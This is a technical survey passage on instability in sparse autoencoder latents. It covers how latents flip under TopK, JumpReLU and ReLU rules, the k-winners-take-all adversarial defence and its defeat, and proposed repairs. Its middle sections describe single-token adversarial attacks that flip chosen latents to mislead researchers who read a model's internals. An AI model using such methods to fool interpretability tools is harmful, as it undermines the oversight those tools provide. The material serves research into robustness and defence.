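*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) proposed replacing every ReLU in a classifier with an operation that keeps the k largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. This is TopK without the ReLU that many SAEs add. Because every layer used it, a change in one layer's active set could alter those of all later layers. The classifiers kept 10% or 20% of the units in each layer, compared with about 1% in an SAE with 12,288 latents and k = 128.

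They asked whether a network could make adversarial inputs "evasive rather than eliminated", since earlier work suggested that accurate classifiers always have some. Most strong attacks use the gradient, which measures how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. In a network full of jumps, the gradient would be useless to an attacker.

Xiao and colleagues reported each classifier's accuracy under the most damaging of several attacks. On CIFAR-10, keeping only 10% of the units raised this accuracy from 0% to 13.1% without adversarial training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with it. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.9% to 89.3% and from 83.5% to 78.9%, respectively. On photographs of house numbers, the same change raised the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack from 42.7% to 56.9%.

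### Why nearby inputs have different active sets

A theorem in the same work gives conditions under which the boundaries are packed closely around an input. It applies to a single layer with m inputs and l units, with zero biases and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution. The layer keeps a fraction γ of its units (k = γl), and γ must be below 0.48.

As with any TopK layer that has no biases, scaling the input doesn't change the active set, so only the part of a disturbance at right angles to the input x matters. Let r be the length of that part divided by the length of x, and write β for r². The theorem says that if

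l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for some large constant C, then with high probability every input at a relative distance of r or more has a different active set from x. To guarantee a change at half the distance, the layer needs slightly more than four times as many units.

The proof starts by comparing x with one other input, x′, where both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is α. Each unit's score on x′ is then α times its score on x, plus an independent random amount whose size is proportional to √(1 − α²). Only the random amounts can change the ranking, because multiplying every score by α preserves it. The active set changes if any selected unit falls below an unselected one. The probability that no units swap falls as more of them lie near the cutoff, and it falls exponentially as k grows.

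The theorem covers every direction around x, so Xiao and colleagues check a finite set of directions, chosen so that every other direction is close to one of them. The number needed grows exponentially with m. The region that shares an active set is convex, so if the active set at a given angle differs from the one at x in every direction, it also differs at all larger angles.

This argument also shows why the theorem doesn't cover ordinary SAEs. Multiplying both sides of the condition by γ gives

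k ≥ C · (m/β) · log(m/γβ)

so k has to be larger than the number of input dimensions. Even the SAEs in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, which have an unusually large k of 256, take 512-dimensional inputs. A trained encoder's directions aren't random either. The tiny top-k gaps measured in that study are better evidence that real TopK SAEs have boundaries close to their inputs.

For a classifier, closely packed boundaries make gradients misleading. While the active sets in all its layers stay the same, the network is linear and its gradient is exact. But if a tiny change moves the input across a boundary, the output jumps and then follows a different slope, and the gradient at the starting point gives no information about either. This makes it hard to search for an adversarial input step by step, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the classifier's answer stays correct on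 the other side of the boundary.

### The defence did not hold

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including k-winners-take-all, using attacks adapted to each one. They tested the CIFAR-10 classifiers that keep 10% of their units:

| Training | Accuracy under attack, original report | Accuracy under attack, re-examination |
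|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues give the original figure for adversarial training as 50.0%.)

The second row matters more because adding k-winners-take-all seems to have removed nearly all the benefit of adversarial training. With an ordinary ReLU, the adversarially trained classifier had an accuracy of 43.6% in the original tests, though a stronger attack might lower that figure somewhat. Tramèr and colleagues offer a general explanation for such results. In adversarial training, a classifier learns from inputs that fool it. If the search used in training can't find those inputs reliably, the classifier won't learn to resist a stronger search.

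The classifier appeared robust in the original tests only because the search for adversarial inputs failed. Those inputs still existed, and there were ways to find them without following the gradient. The jumps may even have created new ones. When Tramèr and colleagues moved an image in a random direction, changes of at most 0.1% made the classifier's scores jump repeatedly. They suggest that such fluctuations could produce wrong answers even where an ordinary classifier would be correct and confident.

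*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested the defence against attackers who couldn't see the network's weights. In almost all cases, the defended network did about as well as an undefended one, or slightly worse. The paper attributes the slightly worse results on CIFAR-10 to differences between the software libraries used for the two networks, which lowered the defended network's accuracy even on unaltered images.

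Neither re-examination included the JumpReLU retrofit, so they don't show that it fails in the same way. The retrofit's own results still give reason for doubt, because the improvement was much smaller under the stronger attack.

### When the target is the active set

Researchers read an SAE's active set directly, so an attacker who wants to mislead them only needs to flip the right latents. An attack on a classifier succeeds only if it changes the label, no matter how much the active sets inside the network change.

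Closely packed boundaries do not protect against that. Xiao and colleagues also prove that if k is fixed and a random layer is wide enough, inputs that point in sufficiently different directions have no active units in common. They use this to explain why their classifiers are easy to train, since the network can adjust its response to one image without affecting others. But an SAE with this property would be almost useless for interpretation, because two texts about the same subject might share no latents.

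The discontinuity doesn't hide much in an SAE either. The pre-activations are linear functions of the activation vector, and the jump comes only after them. Anyone who knows the encoder's weights can calculate how large a disturbance must be to flip a given latent. For the running example's scores of (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.03), with encoder directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the shortest disturbances are:

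| Change | ReLU | JumpReLU, threshold 0.495 | TopK, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch latent 1 off | 0.90 | 0.405 | 0.32 |
| Switch latent 2 off | 0.52 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
| Flip latent 4 | 0.03 (off) | 0.465 (on) | 0.39 (on) |

On these scores, JumpReLU and TopK make the two strongest latents easier to switch off and latent 4 harder to flip, so whether a discontinuous rule helps an attacker depends on which latent they target. Trained SAEs will have different scores under each rule, so we can't use the table to rank the three functions in general.

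These distances apply to an attacker who can change the activation vector freely. An attacker who can only edit the text has to change the vector through the language model, which limits the changes they can make.

### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested what such a person could achieve. They call an SAE robust if texts that differ slightly have similar latents and texts that differ greatly have dissimilar ones. For a text x₁, the first half of the definition asks for

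the largest d_z(x₁, x₁′) over all texts x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε

where d_x is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and d_z measures how different their latents are. The larger the result, the less robust the SAE. The second half looks for a text far from x₁ whose latents are nevertheless similar.

Counting edits is a convenient way to measure how much a text changes, but an imperfect way to measure how much its meaning changes. Li and colleagues assume that the two are roughly proportional. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one token but reverses the verdict, so an SAE's latents ought to change in response.

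The researchers allowed only one token to be replaced or added per text. They used JumpReLU SAEs from the *Gemma Scope* collection for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and TopK SAEs for Llama 3 8B. The texts included harmful instructions, news headlines, film reviews, and sentences about art and science. They paired each text with an unrelated one and kept pairs whose active latents initially overlapped by less than 30% (35% for Gemma 2 2B). They then added "The previous sentence is about" and read the latents at the last token.

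The concept overlap ratio of two texts is the share of the k strongest latents on one that are also among the k strongest on the other. It is higher than the Jaccard overlap for the same pair, unless the two sets of latents are identical or have nothing in common. For example, an overlap ratio of 25% is a Jaccard overlap of about 14%.

In Li and colleagues' main experiment, on a JumpReLU SAE with 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, one adversarial token reduced the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. When they tried to imitate the unrelated text instead, one token nearly doubled the overlap with it. They also tried to flip particular latents, and succeeded with more than 60% of those they chose, and with about 90% when trying to switch a latent off. Results for the other models and SAEs followed similar trends.

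These figures average over separate attempts at every position in the text, so an attacker who could pick the best position would do at least as well. The attacks consistently failed only at switching on the latents with the lowest activations, a failure that Li and colleagues attribute mostly to dead latents.

The discontinuity barely hindered the search for a suitable token, because the search was guided by the pre-activations, which are computed before the jump that made gradients useless in k-winners-take-all classifiers. A discontinuity can therefore obstruct one kind of gradient search even when the active set is easy to change.

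### Did the boundary cause these flips?

As with paraphrases, large changes in the active set don't show that latents were close to switching. Li and colleagues tried to separate the SAE's fragility from the language model's by training linear probes (simple classifiers that read the activation vector) to detect one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful. The probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often on altered texts than on the originals, and in several cases there was no difference. The researchers also read the model's own summaries of the texts, which rarely reflected the adversarial tokens.

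They conclude that the attacks don't substantially alter the model's internal representations, but the probe results show only that one broad property remained detectable. A linear probe responds to a single direction in the activation vector, so the vector could move a long way at right angles to that direction, switching many latents on or off, without affecting the probe.

When Li and colleagues tried to switch latents off without imitating another text, they chose the latents with the highest activations. Such latents should usually have wide margins, and in Huang and colleagues' JumpReLU test, latents with wide margins rarely switched off on a paraphrase. If one adversarial token can switch off the strongest latents, it has probably changed their scores a lot, so near-ties are an unlikely explanation.

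Harmless edits had a different effect. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym:

| Language model and SAE | Average overlap after a synonym | Chosen latents switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 latents, JumpReLU | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 latents, JumpReLU | 70.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents, JumpReLU | 71.5% | 0.0% |
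| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents, JumpReLU | 68.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents, TopK | 66.2% | 0.0% |

About 30% of the strongest latents changed, but the few at the very top stayed on, as one would expect if synonyms mainly affect latents with small margins.

However, some of that 30% may not be flips, because the measure applies a rank cutoff even to SAEs that don't have one. Li and colleagues set k to the number of latents active on the unrelated text in each pair. Suppose k is 50, while a JumpReLU SAE has 60 active latents on the original text. A latent that falls from 48th to 55th place then counts as lost, even though it is still active.

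The TopK SAE has the lowest overlap in the table, but it is for Llama and the JumpReLU SAEs are all for Gemma, so the language model rather than TopK could explain the difference. In both pairs of Gemma SAEs, the wider SAE's overlap is about 2.5 to 3 points lower, which is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity falls with width.

Two patterns suggest that the language model contributes to the vulnerability. In deeper layers, it was easier to disrupt a text's original latents and harder to make them match those of an unrelated text. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in what the language model represents at each depth. Texts altered to attack one language model also changed the latents of others, though less strongly. Different SAEs have their boundaries in different places, so an edit that worked only by exploiting near-ties in one SAE would be unlikely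 to affect another much more than an ordinary edit would.

Li and colleagues measured overlaps, success rates and probe errors rather than margins, and they didn't compare activation functions on the same language model, so we can't tell from their study whether the boundary caused the flips. To find out, researchers would need to train ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on the same layer of one model, give them the same altered texts, and record each latent's margin alongside the change in its score.

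## Which changes reduce flipping, and what do they cost?

Researchers can reduce flipping by widening margins or by making scores change less between two versions of an input. They can also remove the jumps without preventing the flips, or report more than whether each latent is on or off. Most published proposals aim to improve reconstruction or reduce the number of dead latents, and their main evidence concerns those goals. Huang and colleagues, the main exception, compared eight additions to training by how often latents stayed on when the input was paraphrased.

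The simplest change is to lower k. In the grid of GPT-2 SAEs, lowering k from 128 to 32 raised the average sensitivity of rare latents by 14.8 points. At a width of 12,288 latents, it also raised the reconstruction error by about half, from 0.89 to 1.35. The two sensitivity figures for k = 128 conflict, so there is some doubt about whether a smaller k helps at that width.

### How pairwise rank stabilization works

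Huang and colleagues wanted to keep k at 128 and still lose fewer latents. Their method, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a penalty to the usual reconstruction loss. For each pair of texts, training goes through these steps:

1. Average the token vectors of a text x, and do the same for its paraphrase x′.
2. Find the latents that are active on x.
3. Rank all latents by their scores on x′ and take the R latents just below the rank cutoff, in places k + 1 to k + R. These are the competitors.
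4. Combine the competitors' scores into one value, B = τ · log((1/R) Σ exp(p_j(x′)/τ)), with the sum running over the competitors.
5. Penalise every latent i from step 2 whose score on x′ is less than γ above B. The penalty is λ · max(0, γ − (p_i(x′) − B)), averaged over those latents.

The main setting uses R = 8, τ = 1, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.004. The training pairs number only about 147. (An appendix describes the penalty as applying to rare latents only, but the algorithm applies it to every latent active on x.)

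B lies between the average of the competitors' scores and the highest of them. In the running example with k = 2, the disturbance leaves latents 2 and 4 just below the cutoff, with scores of 0.49 and −0.01. With R = 2, B is 0.27. Latent 2 has just dropped out, but its score is 0.22 above B, so it receives no penalty.

Real scores near the cutoff are much closer together, roughly 0.01 apart in the SAE with k = 128. When R is 8, this puts B about 0.035 below the best competitor. A latent satisfies the penalty once it comes within about 0.025 of that competitor, so the penalty can bring it back to the edge of the top k without guaranteeing that it gets in. A latent can also satisfy the penalty with a negative score, which the ReLU would set to zero.

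The penalty pushes just as hard on latents that fell far below their target as on those that barely missed it. Raising a latent's score by 0.01 reduces the penalty by the same amount whether the latent was 0.02 or 2 short of its target.

### Results on GPT-2

Huang and colleagues trained five SAEs with each added loss, all with 12,288 latents and k = 128, and tested them on the 148 validation pairs:

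| Added loss | Sensitivity of rare latents | Near-cutoff share | Reconstruction error | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 54.0% | 0.880 | 96.7% |
| Pairwise rank stabilization | 0.707 | 54.4% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Paraphrase consistency | 0.655 | 53.7% | 0.886 | 96.6% |
| Contrastive alignment | 0.505 | 54.0% | 0.881 | 96.8% |
| Global margin | 0.428 | 26.8% | 3.584 | 73.2% |
| Global margin and paraphrase consistency | 0.432 | 27.4% | 3.566 | 73.4% |
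| Hinge boundary | 0.580 | 54.2% | 0.889 | 96.6% |
| LSE boundary | 0.586 | 54.0% | 0.888 | 96.7% |
| Rare-band margin | 0.562 | 52.2% | 0.819 | 97.3% |

(Live latents are those that activate on at least one vector in a large sample.)

Paraphrase consistency rewards similar active sets for a text and its paraphrase, and contrastive alignment also encourages agreement between the two versions. The last five losses in the table are all meant to widen the space around the cutoff. The global margin loss applies to every input, while the rare-band version applies only to rare latents. The hinge version compares the last selected latent with the best competitor, and the LSE version compares it with B.

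Rank stabilization raised sensitivity on the validation pairs by 12.3 points and increased the reconstruction error by less than 1%. But the researchers chose the best of sixteen combinations of λ and R using these same pairs, which favours the method. They then tested that setting on 1,712 new pairs from 856 texts, where sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555. This gain of 8.8 points is large compared with the variation between training runs. The average gain over all sixteen settings on the validation pairs was almost the same, 8.7 points.

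Most of the flips remain after the repair. On the new pairs, it reduced the share of rare latents that switch off from about 53% to 44%, preventing about one in six of these losses.

Paraphrase consistency, which does not specifically target the cutoff, gained 7.1 points on the validation pairs. Rank stabilization did better in most of its sixteen settings but worse in the four with the smallest λ. The researchers tested only rank stabilization and the baseline on the new pairs, so rank stabilization's advantage over paraphrase consistency has not been independently confirmed.

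### Widening every gap costs more and fails

The global margin loss halved the near-cutoff share and raised the mean top-k gap from 0.024 to 0.060. But the reconstruction error quadrupled, and almost a quarter of the latents stopped activating. The resulting SAE, with 12,288 latents and k = 128, reconstructed its inputs worse than an ordinary SAE with 768 latents and k = 16, which had an error of 2.786.

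Rare latents also became less sensitive. At this training length, their sensitivity fell by either 15.6 points or only 3 points, depending on whether the correct baseline is 0.585 or the 0.454 given in one table. The effect was clearer in SAEs trained on fewer tokens, where sensitivity fell by about 25 points at both 200,000 and 1 million tokens.

The wider gap didn't help because a paraphrase often changes a latent's margin by several tenths or more. An extra 0.036 between the last selected latent and the first rejected one therefore prevents few drops. The downside arises because the loss rewards a clear break in the ranking at exactly the 128th latent on every input, even when the input has no natural break there.

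The hinge boundary loss penalises any top-k gap below a target, so it should also have widened the gap. But it left the near-cutoff share at 54.2%, so it may have been too weak to test the idea. The results are therefore evidence against widening gaps by as much as the global margin loss did, but provide little evidence about widening them less.

### What the successful repair says about the diagnosis

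Rank stabilization raised sensitivity but left the near-cutoff share unchanged at 54.4%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the order of latents at the boundary, not from moving latents away from it. Their case for order is weaker than their case against the other explanation.

Sensitivity can evidently rise even when many latents still score close to the cutoff. (The share probably describes ordinary token vectors, while the penalty and the sensitivity test use averages over texts, so the gaps on those averages could still have changed.) This result fits the earlier finding that most paraphrase drops are not near-ties. A training method can prevent such drops by making a latent's score change less between the original text and its paraphrase, even if the gap at the cutoff stays just as small.

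The results for different values of R support this reading. Averaged over the four values of λ, the gain was 9.5 points with R = 8, where the competitors are close to the cutoff, and 8.6 points with R = 64. The difference should be much larger if the penalty worked mainly by resolving near-ties, because scores are about 0.01 apart and a band of 64 lets a latent satisfy the penalty while it is still roughly 0.3 below the cutoff. The method seems to work mainly by raising the scores of latents on paraphrases, wherever those latents ended up in the ranking.

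Some of that rise may have nothing to do with meaning. Huang and colleagues also took rare latents that were active on a text and checked whether they were active on a paraphrase of a different text:

| Rare latents active on the original text that are also active on | Without the repair | With the repair |
|---|---|---|
| its own paraphrase | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| another text's paraphrase | 45.2% | 50.7% |
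| Difference | 23.8 points | 24.8 points |

Retention on the true paraphrase rose by 6.5 points, but activation on the wrong one rose by 5.5. A latent that activates on more texts of every kind will stay on for more paraphrases, but its activation will be less informative. This can happen with TopK because it limits how many latents it selects but not how many of those have positive scores, and because rare latents can displace common ones. The researchers mention an audit in which false positives on unrelated text stayed low, but they give no figures.

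The 45.2% is surprising because these latents are active on at most 5% of ordinary token vectors. Averaging over a text must make some of them active far more often. A sensitivity of 0.585 therefore looks less impressive than it would if latents this rare almost never activated on unrelated texts. A repair should raise the first row and also widen the difference between the two rows.

### Little effect on Qwen and none on Gemma

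Rank stabilization increased sensitivity much less outside GPT-2. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, sensitivity rose from 0.929 to 0.946. On Gemma 2 9B, it went from 0.647 to 0.639, a change no larger than the uncertainty. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the near-cutoff share indicates how much a repair can help, since Gemma has the lowest share, at 18.6%. Qwen's results don't fit this explanation, because it has the highest share of the three, at 74.4%, but gained far less than GPT-2, whose share is 54.0%. Qwen gained less partly because its latents were already reliable. Its gain was about 24% of the drops left to prevent, compared with 30% for GPT-2 on the validation pairs.

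That explanation doesn't work for Gemma, where over a third of rare latents switched off, so there was plenty to repair. If the method works by making scores steadier, it should be able to help even when few scores are near the cutoff. The setting chosen for GPT-2 may not suit Gemma, because λ, τ and γ all depend on the scale of the scores.

No comparable training method has been tested for JumpReLU. Huang and colleagues note that such a method would have to keep each latent's score above its own threshold instead of above its competitors' scores, and they leave its design as a separate question.

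### Soft selection during training

Under TopK, a latent's output jumps because the latent either keeps its whole score or loses all of it. A soft version gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 that changes gradually with the scores. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule to train an SAE that also selects a different number of latents for each input.

A small additional network reads the activation vector and predicts a number k̂, which need not be a whole number. The Soft Top-K operator then assigns each latent a weight so that the weights add up to k̂, and the SAE multiplies each latent's score by its weight. In the running example with k̂ = 2, latent 1 might get a weight near 1, and latents 2 and 3 might get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. After the disturbance, the weights of latents 2 and 3 would roughly swap. Latent 2's activation would fall from 0.31 to 0.20,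 whereas ordinary TopK would drop it from 0.52 to zero.

This smoothness reduces sparsity, because every latent with a positive score keeps some weight. Stępień and colleagues found that an SAE can encode information in latents with tiny weights. Lowering the temperature moves the weights closer to 0 or 1, but very low temperatures cause numerical problems. In the last phase of training, they therefore freeze the network that predicts k̂ and switch to ordinary TopK, with k̂ rounded to a whole number. The finished SAE uses the same rule.

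So the rank cutoff applies again by the time anyone reads the latents, and rounding k̂ adds a second way for them to flip. If k̂ rises from 2.49 to 2.51, the SAE keeps three latents instead of two, and latent 3 jumps from zero to 0.50 even if no score has changed. Stępień and colleagues present SoftSAE as a better balance between reconstruction and interpretability, with a suitable number of latents for each input. They don't claim that it fixes instability, and its design gives no reason to expect that it would.

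*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses a different function, sparsemax, which is both continuous and sparse. Sparsemax finds the list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and lie closest to the scores. In effect, it subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero. For the running example:

| | Scores | Amount subtracted | Sparsemax output |
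|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.03) | 0.307 | (0.593, 0.213, 0.193, 0) |
| After | (0.90, 0.49, 0.51, −0.01) | 0.300 | (0.600, 0.190, 0.210, 0) |

The output never changes by more than the scores do, so it has no jumps. Latents still switch on and off where their score equals the amount subtracted, and that amount depends on the other latents. The subtraction also shrinks every active latent, as a negative ReLU bias does. Because the outputs always sum to 1, an SAE needs another way to represent the overall strength of the features. The stated aim of *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* is to set the number of active latents without a sparsity penalty or a hand-picked k. The function is also continuous, but that doesn't determine how many latents lie near zero.

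### Random gates

In *Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) add randomness to the choice of latents. (This is a different group from the one that tested single-token attacks.) Their gates follow the Binary Concrete distribution, a smooth substitute for a coin toss. In its usual form, the gate for latent i is

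g_i = σ((ℓ_i + log u − log(1 − u)) / T)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the logistic function, and ℓ_i sets how likely the gate is to open. At a low temperature T, nearly every draw is close to 0 or 1, and the share close to 1 is σ(ℓ_i). Because the gate is a smooth function of ℓ_i, training can adjust it by gradient descent. A latent that would rarely make the top k also gets an occasional chance to activate and learn.

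On GPT-2 and Qwen3, the method gave better trade-offs than the baselines when few latents were active, and kept more latents alive. The size of a latent's activation also better matched the confidence that its feature was present. This could help with borderline latents, because a person could treat a low activation as a doubtful detection.

The gains from random gates are in reconstruction, live latents and calibration. Whether random gates also reduce flipping depends on how people compute the latent values after training. If they draw new gates each time, the same input can activate different latents, as happened with the noisy scores in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*. If they use a fixed rule, such as keeping the k most likely latents, two latents can still tie for the last place. Averaging over many draws would make the values change smoothly, but it would take more computation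 and leave more latents nonzero.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* also combines a random encoder with a gating mechanism. One reported benefit is that this smooths out local minima, poor solutions where training can get stuck, so the randomness helps training here too.

### The elastic-net SAE

Chaudhry and colleagues keep the ReLU, which has no jump, and try to make its activations more stable by changing the penalties. Their SAE minimises

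½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ w_i a_i + λ₂ Σ a_i²

An elastic net penalizes both the activations and their squares. The weights w_i adapt during training. Each latent's weight is the square root of the ratio of a reference activation to the latent's average activation, kept between 0.01 and 10. A latent whose average activation is a hundredth of the reference therefore has a weight of 10, and one whose average is four times the reference has a weight of 0.5.

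The squared term is there for stability. If two input vectors differ by a distance δ, the researchers prove that the best activations for them differ by at most

δ / (2√(2λ₂))

This is a Lipschitz bound, meaning that the output can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. It applies to the exact minimum of the formula above, with the decoder directions and weights held fixed. The trained SAE instead computes ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc) in one pass, and the squared penalty puts no such limit on the encoder weights W_enc. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a stable target is easier for the encoder to learn, which is plausible but doesn't guarantee that the encoder satisfies the bound.

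Any ReLU encoder already has a Lipschitz bound set by its weights, so the theorem doesn't show that an elastic-net SAE is more stable in use than an ordinary ReLU SAE.

The bound is also loose at the researchers' setting of λ₂ = 0.0001, where it allows the activations to move up to 35 times as far as the input. In the earlier example of two near-duplicate latents, the exact L1 activations moved ten times as far as the input, and adding the squared penalty at this strength reduces that only to 9.8 times. Halving the movement would take a λ₂ fifty times as large, and the researchers warn that too large a λ₂ makes the activations dense and hard to interpret.

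Their experiments compare the method with TopK:

| Language model and approximate L0 | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, elastic net | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 16 | 68.0% | 63.2% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 70M, 32 | 76.0% | 71.9% | 13.9% | 1.3% |
| Pythia 70M, 128 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 | 50.5% | 19.9% | 88.0% | 55.4% |
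| Llama 3.1 8B, 64 | 58.0% | 40.0% | 80.2% | 45.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128 | 65.6% | 46.9% | 80.3% | 39.3% |

Reconstruction worsens modestly on Pythia and severely on Llama. The TopK SAEs lacked the usual remedies for dead latents. With such remedies, Gao and colleagues had only 7% dead latents in an SAE with 16 million latents, so the elastic net's advantage over a standard TopK SAE is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Shrinkage also remained. On Pythia at an L0 of 128, the total size of the entries in the elastic net's reconstruction was 88% of the input's, compared with 95% for TopK.

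Chaudhry and colleagues say their evaluation covers the geometric and statistical properties of the activations. Those include how similar the decoder directions are and how evenly activity is spread across latents. These properties may affect stability, but they don't measure whether a latent stays on when the input changes.

### Changing the rule after training

Replacing the activation function of a trained SAE takes almost no compute, because it needs no retraining. As described earlier, Gao and colleagues found that a fixed threshold matches the rank cutoff in a TopK SAE only under certain conditions. They found no such limit for ReLU SAEs. They judged all these replacements by reconstruction, not stability.

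*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each exactly solve a small problem, which is to stay close to the scores while obeying a particular sparsity rule. Changing the function after training therefore changes the rule, but the encoder and decoder directions still suit the old one, which is one reason the replacement can do harm.

BatchTopK SAEs normally switch to a fixed threshold after training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, trains its SAEs with BatchTopK, then applies a fixed threshold estimated from training.

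A fixed threshold stops latents from displacing one another, but that alone may not reduce flips much. Suppose there are D latents per unit of score around the cutoff, and a disturbance changes each score independently by Δ. TopK and a threshold at the same level then give the same expected number of flips, because under either one about D · E|Δ|/2 latents turn off and the same number turn on.

TopK and fixed thresholds respond differently to shifts in latents' scores. If a disturbance raises every score by 0.02, the ranking stays the same and TopK has no flips, but a fixed threshold turns on every latent that was less than 0.02 below it. If only a few competitors rise, TopK may turn off a latent whose own score hasn't changed, which a fixed threshold would keep on. The better choice depends on how real disturbances move the scores, and reconstruction tests can't show that.

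Reading a TopK SAE with a smaller k than it had in training looks more promising, because the strongest latents are further apart in score than those near the cutoff. In Huang and colleagues' SAE with k = 128, the median margin of the selected latents is 0.875. Keeping only the strongest quarter, or about 32 per text, would raise the cutoff by about 2.1 and the median margin to about 2.4. A paraphrase that changes margins by about 1 should then switch off a smaller share of the selected latents. However, the description would lose the other 96 latents, and the reconstruction would get worse. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it would get worse gradually, since a TopK SAE still gives a reasonable reconstruction from its strongest latents alone.

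### Reporting margins beside on/off labels

A researcher can also leave the SAE as it is and report how close each latent was to switching. Under TopK with k = 2, the running example would look like this:

| Latent | Label before | Margin before | Label after | Margin after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On | 0.40 | On | 0.41 |
| 2 | On | 0.02 | Off | −0.02 |
| 3 | Off | −0.02 | On | 0.02 |
| 4 | Off | −0.49 | Off | −0.52 |

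A negative margin is how far an inactive latent fell below the cutoff. The margins show that latents 2 and 3 were close to the cutoff both times and hardly moved, although the labels make it look as if one feature disappeared and another replaced it.

Margins change continuously under all three functions because they are computed from pre-activation scores, before any jump. Using them doesn't require changing the reconstruction or the training. Storing a margin for every latent would take thousands of numbers per token instead of a few dozen, but a researcher could store margins only for the active latents and those that nearly activated.

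The size of a latent's margin above its threshold depends on the SAE's score scale, so it is easier to interpret alongside how often latents with similar margins stay active when a text is paraphrased. In the *Gemma Scope* SAE that Huang and colleagues tested, 38% of the active latents nearest their thresholds stayed active after a paraphrase, compared with 98% of those furthest above. Someone using that SAE could use such rates to estimate how likely each active latent is to stay active. The rates would apply to similar texts and to averaged vectors, so a detector that reads one token at a time would need its own test.

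Huang and colleagues recommend reporting sensitivity alongside reconstruction and sparsity. Measuring it requires running one set of paraphrases through the SAE. In their tests, sensitivity was the only measurement that distinguished SAEs with rank stabilization from those without it.

Sensitivity describes how a latent behaves on average. When a latent switches off between two versions of a text, its margins on both versions show whether it only narrowly missed the cutoff.
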